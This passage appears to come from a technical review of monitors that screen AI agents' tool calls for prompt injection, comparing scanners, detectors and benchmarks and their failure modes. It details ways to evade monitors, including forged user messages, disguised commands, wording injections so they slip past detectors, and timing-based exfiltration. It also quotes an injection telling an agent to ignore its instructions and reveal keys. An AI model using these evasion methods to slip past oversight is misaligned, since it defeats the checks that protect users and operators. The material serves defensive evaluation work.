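Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a formula for the cases in between. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the bad cases that a monitor blocks and the good cases that it allows. A monitor that guesses scores 50%. For a monitor that reads one record:

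- Balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the good and bad records differ as groups. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose 30% of injected calls are of kinds that harmless work never produces, and the other 70% are distributed just like harmless calls. TV is then 0.3, and no scanner can exceed 65% accuracy. A perfect set of signatures would reach that figure by catching the distinctive 30% without false alarms. To catch more, it would also have to block some harmless calls.

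### Adding context

A gate could use the session's history, the user's request or other evidence as well as the call's text. This helps if the evidence differs between benign and malicious cases and the attacker can't forge it.

Session history passes this test when the earlier steps are unusual. Few harmless sessions read a browser cookie and then contact an unknown host, so the pair of calls is much more suspicious than the second call alone. But in the example with the legal emails, both assistants read the inbox and then sent a message, so a session rule can't distinguish them any better than a rule for one call.

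The user's request does differ in that example, so a gate that could also see the request could block the confirmation for the user who asked only for a summary. The threat model in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) takes the user's request as the only trusted statement of intent, and counts an executed call as a failure if it has side effects and differs from what the request authorises. This comparison is easy for a request such as "reply to Peter" but harder for "deal with whatever is in my inbox", because the right actions then depend on the emails' contents. *Kairos* (2026) describes the general difficulty: the monitor cannot specify intent in advance and can only approximate provenance.

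Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email is an attack if the claim is false, but if it is true, the refund may be proper, and a defence that ignores everything in emails will block it. More text doesn't help to establish whether the claim is true if the attacker wrote that text. In their tests, an attacking model that could revise its emails got an assistant to send an unauthorised message in 96.7% of scenarios, against 0.67% for the original emails. The most common successful method was to forge an earlier message from the user. A gate that passed the same conversation to a language model without recording who wrote each part could be fooled in the same way.

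Independent verification removes the ambiguity. The gate can check the sender's identity cryptographically, look up the approval in a company's own records, or ask the user. Each method covers only some claims, and asking the user too often removes much of the benefit of having an agent.

The defender can also run the model a second time without the user's task. *MetaPI* (2026), a paper on building prompt-injection tests, describes a defence that gives the model only the tool results and stores the calls it then proposes as signatures. If the agent's real call matches one of them, it probably came from the tool results and not from the user. The signatures are specific to the session, and nobody has to write them in advance. The defence requires an additional model run after every response, and a harmless call can still match if the user's task and the tool results happen to prompt the same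 action.

Xu's experiments suggest that the second run has to be real. When language models had to detect whether a chat service had revealed another customer's data, those that only predicted how a second run would have turned out scored 50.4%, which is chance. With an actual second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two, they scored 90.0%. The results also depended on how much of the response was compared. Comparing only the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. Comparing the whole response caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean traffic, because a model rarely words an answer the same way twice.

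Some useful evidence never appears in a log. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports a readout of a model's internal activity during AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted injections. Given an injected call and another call to the same tool, the readout ranked the injected one as more suspicious 92% of the time for one model and 94% for another. So two calls can look alike as text while the model's internal state differs. A company that rents a model usually has no access to that state. Even when the readout was set to flag 10% of harmless calls, it missed 12% and 11% of the injected ones.

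Finally, *Kairos* proposes that a gate hold back a call's outside effects while the agent carries on, then release or cancel them later. A monitor with this ability can enforce strictly more rules than one that must allow or refuse at once. For example, it could hold a payment until the confirmation arrives, which would enforce the rule that the ordinary gate could not. Waiting helps against injection only if new evidence arrives in the meantime.

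### When attacks are rare

Even when harmless and malicious calls differ, most alerts can be false, as in the earlier example of a service with 10,000 calls a day. Axelsson calculated this effect for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base rate is the share of events that are attacks, and the fallacy is ignoring it when judging an alert. He assumed a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alerts would be real.

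The same calculation works for tool calls. Let p be the share of calls that are malicious, d the share of malicious calls that the scanner detects, and f the false positive rate:

- Share of alerts that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that 1 call in 10,000 is malicious, that the scanner detects 95% of those, and that its false positive rate is 1.2%, a figure from a published test of one pattern scanner. The first two numbers are assumptions. A million calls then give:

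| | Calls | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 12,000 | about 988,000 |

Only 95 of roughly 12,100 alerts are real, which is under 1%. Even if the scanner caught all 100 attacks, more than 99% of its alerts would still be false. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1.2% to about 1 in 10,500.

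Axelsson argued that a person who receives mostly false alarms soon learns to ignore them all. He had no studies of security staff, but research on operators of power stations and other plants suggested that people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. If users must approve the calls a scanner flags, they may likewise start to click "allow" without reading.

False flags can also disrupt a single task. If a session has 200 harmless calls, each with an independent 1.2% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.988²⁰⁰, or about 91%, so most sessions of that length would be interrupted.

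In practice the errors are often not independent. A fixed rule makes the same mistake on the same call every time, so the monitoring agent in Yang's example, which keeps requesting a health page, will trigger the same rule all day, while an agent that only books meetings may never trigger it. At a false-flag rate of 1.2% per call, sessions of 200 calls average 2.4 false flags. If one session in ten has 24 and the rest have none, the average is the same but only 10% of sessions are affected, and one exception for the health page may clear all 24. But correlated errors also make detection harder, because an attack with five calls doesn't give the scanner five separate chances if the same disguise hides all five.

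Individual rules can also differ widely from the average rate for the whole rule set. Axelsson pointed out that a signature's designer can trade detection against false alarms by making the signature broader or narrower. Suppose a narrow rule, such as one for the metadata address, catches only 20% of attacks but flags one harmless call in a million. In the example above, it would give 20 true alerts and one false one. An operator could reasonably let that rule block calls by itself and log matches on broader rules.

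### What fixed rules offer

Fixed rules have some advantages that don't depend on high detection rates. They are deterministic, so a scanner returns the same verdict each time it gets the same call, history and rule set. An operator can replay last month's log against a new rule before switching it on, and can tell a user exactly which rule blocked a call. Rules also combine predictably. Schneider showed that several monitors used together enforce all their rules at once, so a new blocking rule can't weaken an old one, although it can add false positives.

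*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a deterministic monitor can keep an agent within a written policy whatever the agent proposes. The proof assumes nothing about how the language model behaves, so it holds even if an injection has taken over the model completely. The hard part is writing the policy correctly. *Tether* used a policy with 24 rules in its experiments, along with many allowlists and exemptions for particular paths, and describes writing such policies as tedious and prone to error.

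Pattern matching also doesn't depend on how persuasive a call's text is. An LLM judge has to read the call to assess it, and Ray cites evidence that text injected into the input can shift a judge's decisions. An attacker can still disguise a call so that it no longer matches a pattern, and deterministic matching makes this easier, because anyone with a copy of the rules can test calls against them in private. Axelsson expected that makers of commercial detectors would be unable to keep their signatures secret, and the rules of open-source scanners are already public.

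A simple rule can beat a language model when the call's text does contain the evidence. One of Xu's tests included leaks that were obvious from the type of data, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program scored 100% by checking each value against a list of valid ones for its field. Nine language models, which didn't have that list, averaged 60.9%. When Xu told the models to check whether each value was of the right kind, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

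All these guarantees require that every action reaches the monitor in a form it can interpret. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if it lists every way to send a message. *Kairos* similarly criticizes gates that check tool calls because they cover only the actions an agent declares. If an agent gets permission to run a script, the script can open network connections without making another tool call.

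## Tests on labelled tool calls

In a labelled test, researchers decide the right verdict for each tool call in advance, then count how often a scanner returns it. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, and they show the effect of any change to the rules. In tests published by their own developers, AEGIS stopped all 48 attacks, and AgentTrust's rules gave the right verdict on about 95% of 930 calls. Both scores depend heavily on how the developers chose and labelled the calls.

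### The calls and their labels

Yuan and colleagues based AEGIS's 48 attacks on earlier agent-security benchmarks and on techniques documented by OWASP, a non-profit organisation that catalogues software weaknesses. They also sampled 500 harmless calls from what they describe as production-like workflows, including database queries, file reads and API requests.

Yang tested AgentTrust on two sets of scenarios. The internal set has 300, with 50 in each of six areas: file operations, network access, running code, exposure of credentials, data theft and system settings. Yang tried to match dangerous calls with similar harmless ones, so that a scanner could not succeed by looking for keywords. For example, the right verdict is "allow" for opening a project's introductory file and "warn" for opening its secrets file. The second set has 630 scenarios, covering a wider range of developer tools and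 including 30 commands that Yang wrote to defeat pattern matching.

| Test set | Dangerous calls | Calls that deserve a warning | Harmless calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 48 | None | 500 |
| AgentTrust, internal | 129 | 38 | 133 |
| AgentTrust, second set | 344 | 98 | 188 |

Yang labelled the internal set by a written procedure. An irreversible action gets a risk rating of at least high. The rating rises if the action reaches beyond the project's folder, and again if it involves credentials. Calls rated high or critical get the label "block". Yang describes how outside reviewers could check these labels but reports no such check.

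In AgentTrust's error rates, a miss is a call labelled "block" that AgentTrust allowed or only warned about, so a dangerous call sent to a reviewer counts as caught. A false positive is a harmless call that gets any verdict except "allow", including a warning, even though a call with a warning still runs.

### How many attacks the rules caught

The attacks in AEGIS's tests were 11 SQL injections, 11 prompt injections, eight shell injections, seven path traversals, six reads of sensitive files, three deeply nested payloads and two attempts to send data out of the organisation. AEGIS stopped them all, counting one nested payload that it flagged only because it had reached its depth limit. None of the attacks tested its personal-data pattern.

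A perfect score on a small test is compatible with a fairly high miss rate. If a scanner catches all of n attacks, and those attacks are a random sample, the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is:

- Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is about 6% for all 48 attacks but 78% for the two data-theft attacks, so the test provides almost no information about data theft. Testing more large thefts would not have shown anything about small ones, which fall below the 5 KB threshold of AEGIS's only pattern for data theft. The 48 attacks were also selected from known techniques, so the true uncertainty is greater than the formula implies.

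Yang compared AgentTrust with three alternatives. The first was a denylist of 50 regular expressions for well-known dangerous commands. The second was DeepSeek-V3, a general language model released in December 2024, given a short prompt to return a verdict. The third was NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for controlling chatbots, which Yang adapted to judge tool calls and ran with the same DeepSeek model. The last row of the table gives results for AgentTrust's rules combined with DeepSeek-V3.

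| Method | Misses, internal set | False positives, internal set | Misses, second set | False positives, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist of 50 patterns | 88.4% | 0.0% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.0% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| AgentTrust's rules | 5.4% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| AgentTrust's rules and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% | 9.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

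On the internal set, the denylist missed 114 of 129 dangerous calls, while AgentTrust's rules missed seven. Yang concludes that keyword-style defences cannot keep up with the variety of commands agents produce, but AgentTrust's 170 rules are also regular expressions. They did better because they cover more of the calls in the test. A 50-pattern denylist written by someone else might have done better or worse than this one.

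NeMo Guardrails flagged 128 of the 133 harmless calls (96.2%). Yang attributes this to its design for chat moderation, where an unnecessary refusal does little harm. When Yang asked the same language model directly, it flagged only 10 of the harmless calls. Most of the false alarms therefore came from the set-up around the model, and the 96.2% rate is not a general result about language models.

### Disguised commands and sequences of calls

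Yang also switched off AgentTrust's components one at a time. Removing the normaliser, which undoes disguises in shell commands, changed nothing on the internal set, because that set has few disguised commands. On the second set, removing it raised the miss rate from 6.4% to 15.7%, or from 22 to 54 of the 344 dangerous calls. Yang calls the normaliser the most valuable single component.

AgentTrust gave the right verdict on about 93% of the disguised commands. The normaliser can explain only part of this result, although Yang credits it with all of it. The second set contains about 95 disguised commands by Yang's total, or 120 if one adds up the separate batches, and switching off the normaliser reduced the number of correct verdicts by only 32. AgentTrust must therefore have judged more than half of the disguised commands correctly without it, perhaps because the disguise left another suspicious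 part of the command visible. The normaliser still prevented more than half of the misses that would otherwise have occurred.

Switching off the session rules had no measurable effect on either set. Yang explains that the test cleared the session's history after each scenario, so a rule that needs several calls could never fire. The test therefore can't show whether session rules work. It does show that they take about 1.6 milliseconds per call, which was most of AgentTrust's processing time. Yang plans a set of attacks with three to five steps, where each step is harmless by itself. Until somebody runs such a test, only worked examples support AgentTrust's seven chains.

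### Harmless calls that the rules flagged

AEGIS flagged six of the 500 harmless calls, which is the 1.2% used in the base-rate calculation above. Given the sample size, the true rate for similar traffic could plausibly be between 0.6% and 2.6%. All six were ordinary database queries that joined conditions with *or*.

The pattern that flagged these calls comes from web form security, where someone who types a database condition into a name field is probably attacking the site. An agent with a database tool writes the whole query itself, and conditions joined by OR are normal in queries, so the pattern also matches routine calls.

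Yuan and colleagues do not say how many of the 500 calls were queries. If 100 were, the false-alarm rate for queries would be 6%, and an agent that worked only with databases would trigger a false alarm about once every 17 calls. They suggest making exceptions for individual tools, but this would switch the pattern off for the database tool, where an attack of this kind would do the most damage.

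AgentTrust's rules flagged three of 133 harmless calls in the internal set and four of 188 in the second. These false alarms are too few to show which kinds of ordinary work the rules would wrongly flag.

A low false positive rate on one type of text also may not predict the rate on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) shows this for detectors that look for prompt injections in incoming text. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool results from AgentDojo, enough to stop 69.1% of tasks. On harmless tool results from τ-bench, another set of agent tasks, it flagged 66.9%. Across all the detectors, false positive rates on tool results ranged from zero to over 90%. Rates on ordinary text did not predict which detectors would do badly on tool results, though their ranking on one set of agent tasks predicted their ranking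 on the other. A scanner of tool calls reads different text, so these figures do not carry over to it, but an operator has good reason to measure false positives on the agent's own traffic before trusting a published rate of 1% or 2%.

### Adding a language model

In the combined version of AgentTrust, the rules run first. If they return "block", that verdict stands. Otherwise the software also queries DeepSeek-V3 and applies the stricter of the two verdicts. On the second set, this reduced misses from 22 of 344 dangerous calls to one, and raised false positives from four of 188 harmless calls to nine.

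By itself, DeepSeek-V3 missed six dangerous calls and flagged six harmless ones. Judging by the individual counts, combining it with the rules seems to have worked because the two missed mostly different calls, so each caught nearly everything that the other let through. Their false alarms were also mostly different, and the combination produced nearly all of them.

Yang found that the model tended to flag routine but less common commands, such as copying files to a staging server, where a company runs trials before a release. The model had no information about the company's policies or about which machines were only for testing. Yang suggests supplying this information in the prompt but has not tested the idea.

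DeepSeek-V3 alone missed fewer dangerous calls than AgentTrust's rules on both sets, although Yang writes that AgentTrust is better on every measure. The rules produced fewer false positives, were more accurate overall and ran faster, taking about two milliseconds per call compared with about 1.3 seconds for the model. AEGIS also adds little delay. Yuan and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls on a local installation, while an agent's own model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

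Overall accuracy on the second set fell from 95.4% to 90.5% when Yang added the model. Yang attributes the drop to harmless calls outnumbering dangerous ones, so that the extra false positives outweigh the avoided misses, but the set has 344 dangerous calls and only 188 harmless ones. The model prevented 21 misses and added five false positives, so most of the additional errors must have been calls that deserved a warning but got a stricter verdict, or dangerous calls that went to review, which count as wrong verdicts but not as misses. The miss rate and false positive rate are more useful than accuracy for choosing between the two versions.

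Yang also tried asking the model only when the rules had returned "warn" or "review". On the internal set, this reportedly kept about 80% of the reduction in misses, with about 30% of the added false positives. The second figure is puzzling, because a harmless call with a warning already counts as a false positive, so asking the model about it could not add another. Still, the approach could save time and money by consulting the model about far fewer calls.

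None of these tests used a recent model, and Yang reports none in which an attacker wrote text to mislead the judge. The 0.3% miss rate was measured without anyone trying to deceive the model.

### The calls that AgentTrust got wrong

Yang examined nine wrong verdicts on the internal set. They fall into three groups:

- **Misspelled packages (three calls).** The agent installs a software package whose name imitates a well-known one. The command has the same form as any other installation, and AgentTrust has no list of genuine package names to compare it with.
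- **Nested disguises (four calls).** These are the nested encodings that defeat the normaliser.
- **Missing context (two calls).** These include the upload command whose text does not show what it sends.

A database of package names could fix many errors in the first group, and a proper parser for shell commands could fix many in the second. Yang forecasts that such a parser would raise detection of disguised commands from about 93% to about 99%. Errors on uploads are harder to fix, because a gate would have to inspect the data itself or track where it came from.

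The nine errors come from a version of the test with four additional rules. These rules match invented attacker domains in the scenarios, with names no real attacker would use. Without them, AgentTrust makes 15 errors and its accuracy on the internal set falls from 97.0% to 95.0%, so about six correct verdicts depended on the name of the destination. Yang leaves the four rules out of the production software and uses 95.0% as the main result.

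The second set also has two published accuracies, 96.7% and 95.4%, a difference of eight calls. The lower figure comes from the comparison with other methods, which used only the production rules. Yang does not explain the difference. It probably comes from the four additional rules, which account for the similar gap on the internal set, but the paper does not confirm that the higher figure includes them. Beside the 96.7%, Yang reports correct verdicts for about 99% of harmless calls, 96% of those that deserved a warning and 93% of dangerous ones. Weighted by the number of calls in each group, these rates average 95.3%, close to the lower figure. The lower figure is therefore safer to use, and it is the proper comparison for the 95.0% on the internal set.

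### Rules and tests by the same author

Each of these scanners' developers tested it themselves and chose the attacks knowing what its rules could detect. Except for the nested payloads, every attack in AEGIS's test belongs to a category that AEGIS has patterns for. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may miss new variants, and they leave a larger and more varied test to future work.

Yang states that the internal set guided the development of AgentTrust's rules. The results for successive versions, all on the same 300 scenarios with the current labels, show how quickly the rules came to fit it:

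| Version | Rules | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2.0 | 22 | 44.3% |
| 0.3.0 | 68 | 94.0% |
| 0.3.1 | 86 | 97.7% |
| 0.4.0 | 170 | 97.0% |

Adding 46 rules raised accuracy from 44.3% to 94.0%. Adding another 84 later, along with the normaliser, produced two more errors than before. The later rules may well catch attacks that are not in the internal set, but this test cannot show it. Operators also cannot infer from the earlier increase how much the 46 rules would help with unfamiliar calls. Yang set aside 96 of the 300 scenarios for testing, but the published results cover all 300 together.

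Yang wrote the second set to correct for this, after finalizing the rules of version 0.4.0. But whenever a scenario revealed a gap, Yang added a rule for it and kept the scenario in the test. The score therefore measures rules that had already been corrected using the same scenarios, and Yang acknowledges that it is not a result on unseen attacks. The paper does not give the score from before those additions, which would have been a better estimate of how the rules perform on new calls. It also lists 170 rules for both versions 0.4.0 and 0.5.0, so readers cannot work out how many Yang added.

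Detection rates can vary greatly with how attacks are worded. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested prompt-shield, an open-source program that scans text for injections before a model reads it but does not examine tool calls. With only its regular expressions switched on, prompt-shield caught 978 of 1,000 attacks in one public collection, where most attacks openly order the model to ignore its instructions. It caught one of 60 in another, where most attacks use different wording.

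Munirathinam then ran the same patterns on three benchmarks that had not been used to design them. The detection rates were 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2%. Average rates varied more by type of attack: about 92% for explicit orders to override instructions, about 99% for requests to steal data, and about 37% for subtle instructions that resembled a legitimate request. Attacks that steal data usually have to name an account or an address, which a pattern can match. Similarly, a signature for tool calls can match a request to the metadata service but is weak against a malicious email that looks ordinary.

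Another prompt-shield detector looks for sudden changes in writing style within a document and does not use regular expressions. Munirathinam first tested it on documents generated with knowledge of what it measured, in which the injected passages were commands in capital letters surrounded by calm business prose. Together, the detector and the patterns caught all 30 attacks with no false alarms. Munirathinam later generated 50 documents without reference to the detector's settings and worded the injections in the same tone as the surrounding text. On these, the detector alone caught none of the 30 attacks and flagged two of the 20 clean documents. A combination that included the regular expressions and a third detector caught 22 of the attacks.

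That third detector compares incoming text with a list of known attack phrases and allows for synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks that used familiar wording. Munirathinam then rewrote all 20 with words missing from the detector's public synonym list, and it caught none. The samples are small, and a person can vary the wording of an instruction more freely than the address of a metadata service. Even so, a developer or attacker who reads the rules before writing the attacks can produce almost any score, and the attacker has a reason to want a low one.

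### Calls without an agent

In the AEGIS and AgentTrust tests, researchers supplied the calls directly to the scanner instead of collecting them from an AI agent under attack. This matters most for the 11 attacks that Yuan and colleagues classify as prompt injection. In their published example, an agent calls a web-search tool with a query that contains an order to ignore earlier instructions and reveal secret keys. AEGIS blocks the call because it recognises the wording.

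After a successful injection, the agent's calls usually don't contain the injection's wording. In the earlier example from Invariant Labs, the email the agent sent did not repeat any of the attacker's order, so a pattern for injection phrases would not match it. The same pattern could also flag a security researcher's harmless search for information about such phrases. The 11 successes therefore show that AEGIS finds certain phrases in a call's arguments, not that it recognises calls caused by an injection.

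The labels also exclude the hardest cases. Yang's procedure labels an action by its type and content, and Yang notes that anyone who applies it faithfully should give the same action the same label. The procedure does not consider who asked for the action, so deleting a server's files would get the same label whether the request came from an administrator or an injected command. The identical pairs from the previous section, in which only one call is authorised, therefore cannot have different labels in Yang's internal set. This means AgentTrust can score 95% on that set without being able to detect an unauthorised email.

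Each sample in TS-Bench, the benchmark in *ToolSafe* (2026), contains a proposed call and its context, which consists of the available tools, the user's request and the session history. Each sample is labelled "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The benchmark distinguishes calls that a malicious user requested from those that an injection caused, and harmful tools from ordinary tools with risky arguments. The same email to a stranger can be safe in one sample and unsafe in another. A scanner that read only the proposed call would misclassify one of them, which would lower its score.

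The mix of calls in the AgentTrust sets also differs greatly from that in normal work. Yang made more than half of the second set dangerous to test the blocking rules thoroughly. Excluding the calls that deserved a warning, about 99% of AgentTrust's alerts on that set were correct. If one call in 10,000 were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, about 0.4% of alerts would be correct.

Finally, each scenario ends with the gate's verdict, so the test counts a refusal as a success without recording what the agent would have done next. After a refusal, a working agent may give up, ask the user, or try to reach the same goal another way, perhaps with a different tool or a command that no rule covers.

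## Tests on recorded runs of attacked agents

A recorded run contains everything an agent did on a task, including the calls before and after the harmful one. Researchers get such runs by attacking a working agent or by editing the record of a harmless task. Runs are a harder test than single labelled calls because the harmful step may be an ordinary call at an unusual point in the run. For example, an email to a colleague is harmless if the user just asked for it, but may be a leak if the agent just read a stranger's instructions.

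Two datasets from 2026, ACE and TraceSafe, provide most of the evidence below. Neither was used to test a pattern scanner for tool calls. They show what traces different attacks leave, and therefore which attacks such a scanner would probably miss, but not how often it would miss them.

### Which step to flag

According to *StepSafe* (2026), public benchmarks give each run a single label. That label doesn't show whether an alarm came before or after the data left, which matters greatly for a gate. *StepSafe* marks three points in each unsafe run: the first visible sign of trouble, the boundary that the agent should not cross, and the last action that a monitor could still prevent. The monitor should let the agent continue until the first sign, ask for confirmation between that sign and the boundary, and stop the agent once it reaches the boundary. *StepSafe* doesn't count an alarm after the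 last preventable action as prevention.

In the support-ticket example, reading the browser cookie is a warning sign, and sending it to an outside host does the damage. A scanner that flagged only the final comment would correctly identify the session as compromised, but too late to protect the cookie.

Placing these points takes judgement. *StepSafe* uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to place them. In *DreamGuard* (2026), a model suggests the harmful step if the original benchmark has no reliable label for it, and two people then review the suggestion. The harmful step is the earliest action that would cause concrete harm, not one that merely looks sensitive. By that standard, reading a secrets file at the user's request is not harmful, so a signature that flags the file's name would produce a false positive.

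*StepGuard* (2026) describes training data in which each group of runs contains one with an unsafe action, two that begin with the same steps but continue safely, and one that uses the same tools for a legitimate task. A scanner that flagged the unsafe action by tool name alone would also flag the legitimate task.

### How the ACE corpus was built

For *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 sessions of an agent (Claude Haiku 4.5 running in Claude Code), some under attack and some not. They call the collection Agent Cross-Layer Evidence, or ACE. Each session ran in its own container, an isolated environment that the researchers deleted afterwards. All the credentials were fake, and a local trap caught the outgoing traffic.

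The attacks reached the agent in six ways. For about half of the corpus, King and colleagues used 31 real MCP servers and wrote modified versions of each to imitate a compromised software package. In the other sessions, they planted instructions in files, web pages, the agent's memory files or retrieved documents, or had the user ask for something harmful under a harmless pretext.

For each session they kept the list of tools with their descriptions, a transcript with every tool call and result, and a trace of system calls. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do something such as open a file, start another program or send data. An average session produced about 3,500 system calls. A single tool call can cause many of them, including some that have nothing to do with the tool's purpose.

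An attack counted as successful only if its effect appeared in this evidence. For a credential theft, for example, the check might look for a program opening the credential file and then sending data to a particular address. The labels came out as follows:

| Sessions | Number | Treatment in the test |
|---|---|---|
| The attack took effect | 1,358 | Malicious |
| No attack | 1,225 | Not malicious |
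| The agent never used the tampered tool or content | 1,002 | Not malicious |
| An attack that leaves no trace in this evidence | 66 | Not malicious |
| The agent used it, but the expected effect did not appear | 396 | Left out |

The 66 sessions include attacks that hide information in the timing of calls. A detector could miss all of these attacks without lowering its score, so ACE favours attacks that leave evidence.

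The median malicious session started seven programs and contacted 11 outside addresses, the same as the median harmless session. At the 99th percentile, however, malicious sessions started 23,453 programs, compared with 63 for harmless ones. A rule that counts events would therefore catch an attack that floods the machine with work but miss a typical theft.

### What the ACE detectors found

King and colleagues tested ten detectors. Four use counts, lengths and ratios, such as the number of failed tool calls or of files opened. The other six are language models that read the evidence as text. They tested each detector on the tools and transcript alone, on the system calls alone, and on both together. The transcript is similar to what a tool-call scanner reads, but none of the ten detectors uses fixed signatures.

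The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random malicious session a higher score than a random session from the other group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows four detectors on attack families that were absent from their training data or examples:

| Detector | Tools and transcript | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
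| TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-80B, given examples in its prompt | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

Given only the tools and transcript, all ten detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.73 on unfamiliar attacks. The seven trained detectors had scored between 0.87 and 0.94 on the same kind of evidence when their training data included the attack family. Signatures may well have the same weakness, since people also write them from attacks they know.

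The highest score, the Llama model's 0.922, may partly reflect recognition of particular network addresses and temporary file names, which were included in its input. When King and colleagues hid most of these in both training and testing, the score fell to 0.759. XGBoost's score of 0.850 doesn't depend on recognising particular names, because its input contains only numbers.

The labels might also favour system calls, because the success checks for 70 of the 141 attack designs use only those calls. King and colleagues therefore looked separately at 239 malicious sessions whose attacks showed up in the tools or transcript. Even in these sessions, the fine-tuned language models and the pretrained table models did better on unfamiliar attacks when given system calls than when given the transcript.

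Every detector scored complete sessions, so the results apply to post-hoc scans and don't show whether a gate could have stopped an attack in time.

### Two rule-based tools on the same sessions

King and colleagues also tried two existing products that use fixed rules. One, Cisco's MCP scanner, searches the names, descriptions and input formats of tools for suspicious text before the tools are deployed. The researchers ran its ten sets of patterns, without its optional language model, on sessions with MCP servers. The scanner flagged 116 (15.9%) of the 731 sessions in which an attack through a tampered server took effect, and 16.3% of the 1,140 other sessions. Its alerts were therefore no more common in the sessions where an attack succeeded.

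The 15.9% figure reflects how often the patterns in Cisco's scanner found something suspicious in the tool list. The scanner never reads tool calls, so the figure does not measure how well pattern scanners work on runtime calls. In 52 of the 82 malicious server designs, the attack was entirely in the server's code and the tool list was identical to the original, so no pattern for descriptions could have caught it. In 2,068 sessions, 51% of the corpus, the attack route involved no MCP server and Cisco's scanner had nothing to inspect, though a runtime scanner would have had calls to read.

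The test counts sessions in which the agent never used a tampered tool as not malicious, so it recorded a false alarm if the scanner correctly flagged such a tool's poisoned description. The published false positive rate combines these alarms with alarms about clean servers.

On the same sessions, XGBoost caught 92.2% of the successful attacks and flagged 3.8% of the other sessions. But it had trained on attacks from the same families, while the Cisco patterns were used as supplied. Qwen3-80B, which had only 14 examples in its prompt, caught 73.2% and flagged 7.3%. Even XGBoost's lower false-alarm rate would be a problem in normal use, because if one session in 1,000 contained a successful attack, only about 2% of its alerts would be correct.

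The second product was Falco, an open-source rule engine that reads system calls. Its standard rules flagged every session in the corpus, harmless or not. The rules are meant for servers, where programs rarely start a shell or read the system's password file, but Claude Code does both in normal operation. The shell rule fired in 99.3% of harmless sessions and 99.2% of malicious ones.

A rule about connections to unusual ports was more informative, firing in 4.6% of harmless sessions and 13.4% of malicious ones. Ranking sessions by how many different rules fired gave an AUROC of only 0.572 on the held-out attack families. AEGIS had a similar problem on a smaller scale when a pattern from web-form security flagged ordinary database queries. Rules for tool calls would also need to be tested on the normal work of the agent they protect.

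### TraceSafe and its edited runs

For *TraceSafe* (April 2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues had five language models carry out multi-step tasks from an existing benchmark and kept only the runs that succeeded. They then inserted one problem into each run at a step they chose, so they knew exactly which step was unsafe, and deleted everything after it.

The test set has 90 runs for each of 12 kinds of problem. Five concern security: malicious instructions in a tool's description, malicious instructions in a tool's result, and leaks of personal data, API keys or internal data. The other seven are errors such as an invented argument or a call to an outdated tool.

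Chen and colleagues tested 13 general language models and seven guardrails, which are products or models built to filter unsafe content. None of them was a pattern scanner. The table shows how four of them did on the security problems after receiving definitions of the risks. The last column gives the share of harmless runs that each correctly passed.

| Model | Injection in tool description | Injection in tool result | Personal data leak | API key leak | Internal data leak | Harmless runs passed |
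|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 20% | 85% | 89% | 37% | 36% | 86% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 4% | 100% | 82% | 1% | 96% |

The general models Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120b caught most of the unsafe runs but also flagged many harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash flagged nearly four in five of the harmless runs. The guardrails Granite Guardian and Llama Guard passed most harmless runs but missed whole categories of unsafe ones. The test used lighter versions of the proprietary general models, such as GPT-5.4 mini, so the companies' strongest models might do better.

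The wording of the question also made a large difference. Qwen3-14B passed 10% of harmless runs when it had to answer "safe" or "unsafe", but 84% when it had to choose between "harmless" and four broad kinds of risk. Given those choices, it also named the right kind of risk for about 83% of the unsafe runs. The other Qwen3 models also passed far more harmless runs with the longer list of choices, but gpt-oss-120b passed fewer.

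Several features of a run affected detection:

- **Where the problem was.** Every model in the table except Llama Guard caught malicious text in a tool's result more often than in its description. Chen and colleagues suggest that models pay more attention to text near the end of the run.
- **Whether it left an obvious mark.** An exposed key or a tool name missing from the list was easier to detect than a wrong but plausible value. When the models had to name the exact risk, they called 67.6% of the runs with invented argument values harmless.
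- **How long the run was.** Longer runs were not harder. Average accuracy stayed about level up to 22,000 characters and then rose, and it was better for runs with 15 or more steps than for runs with five.

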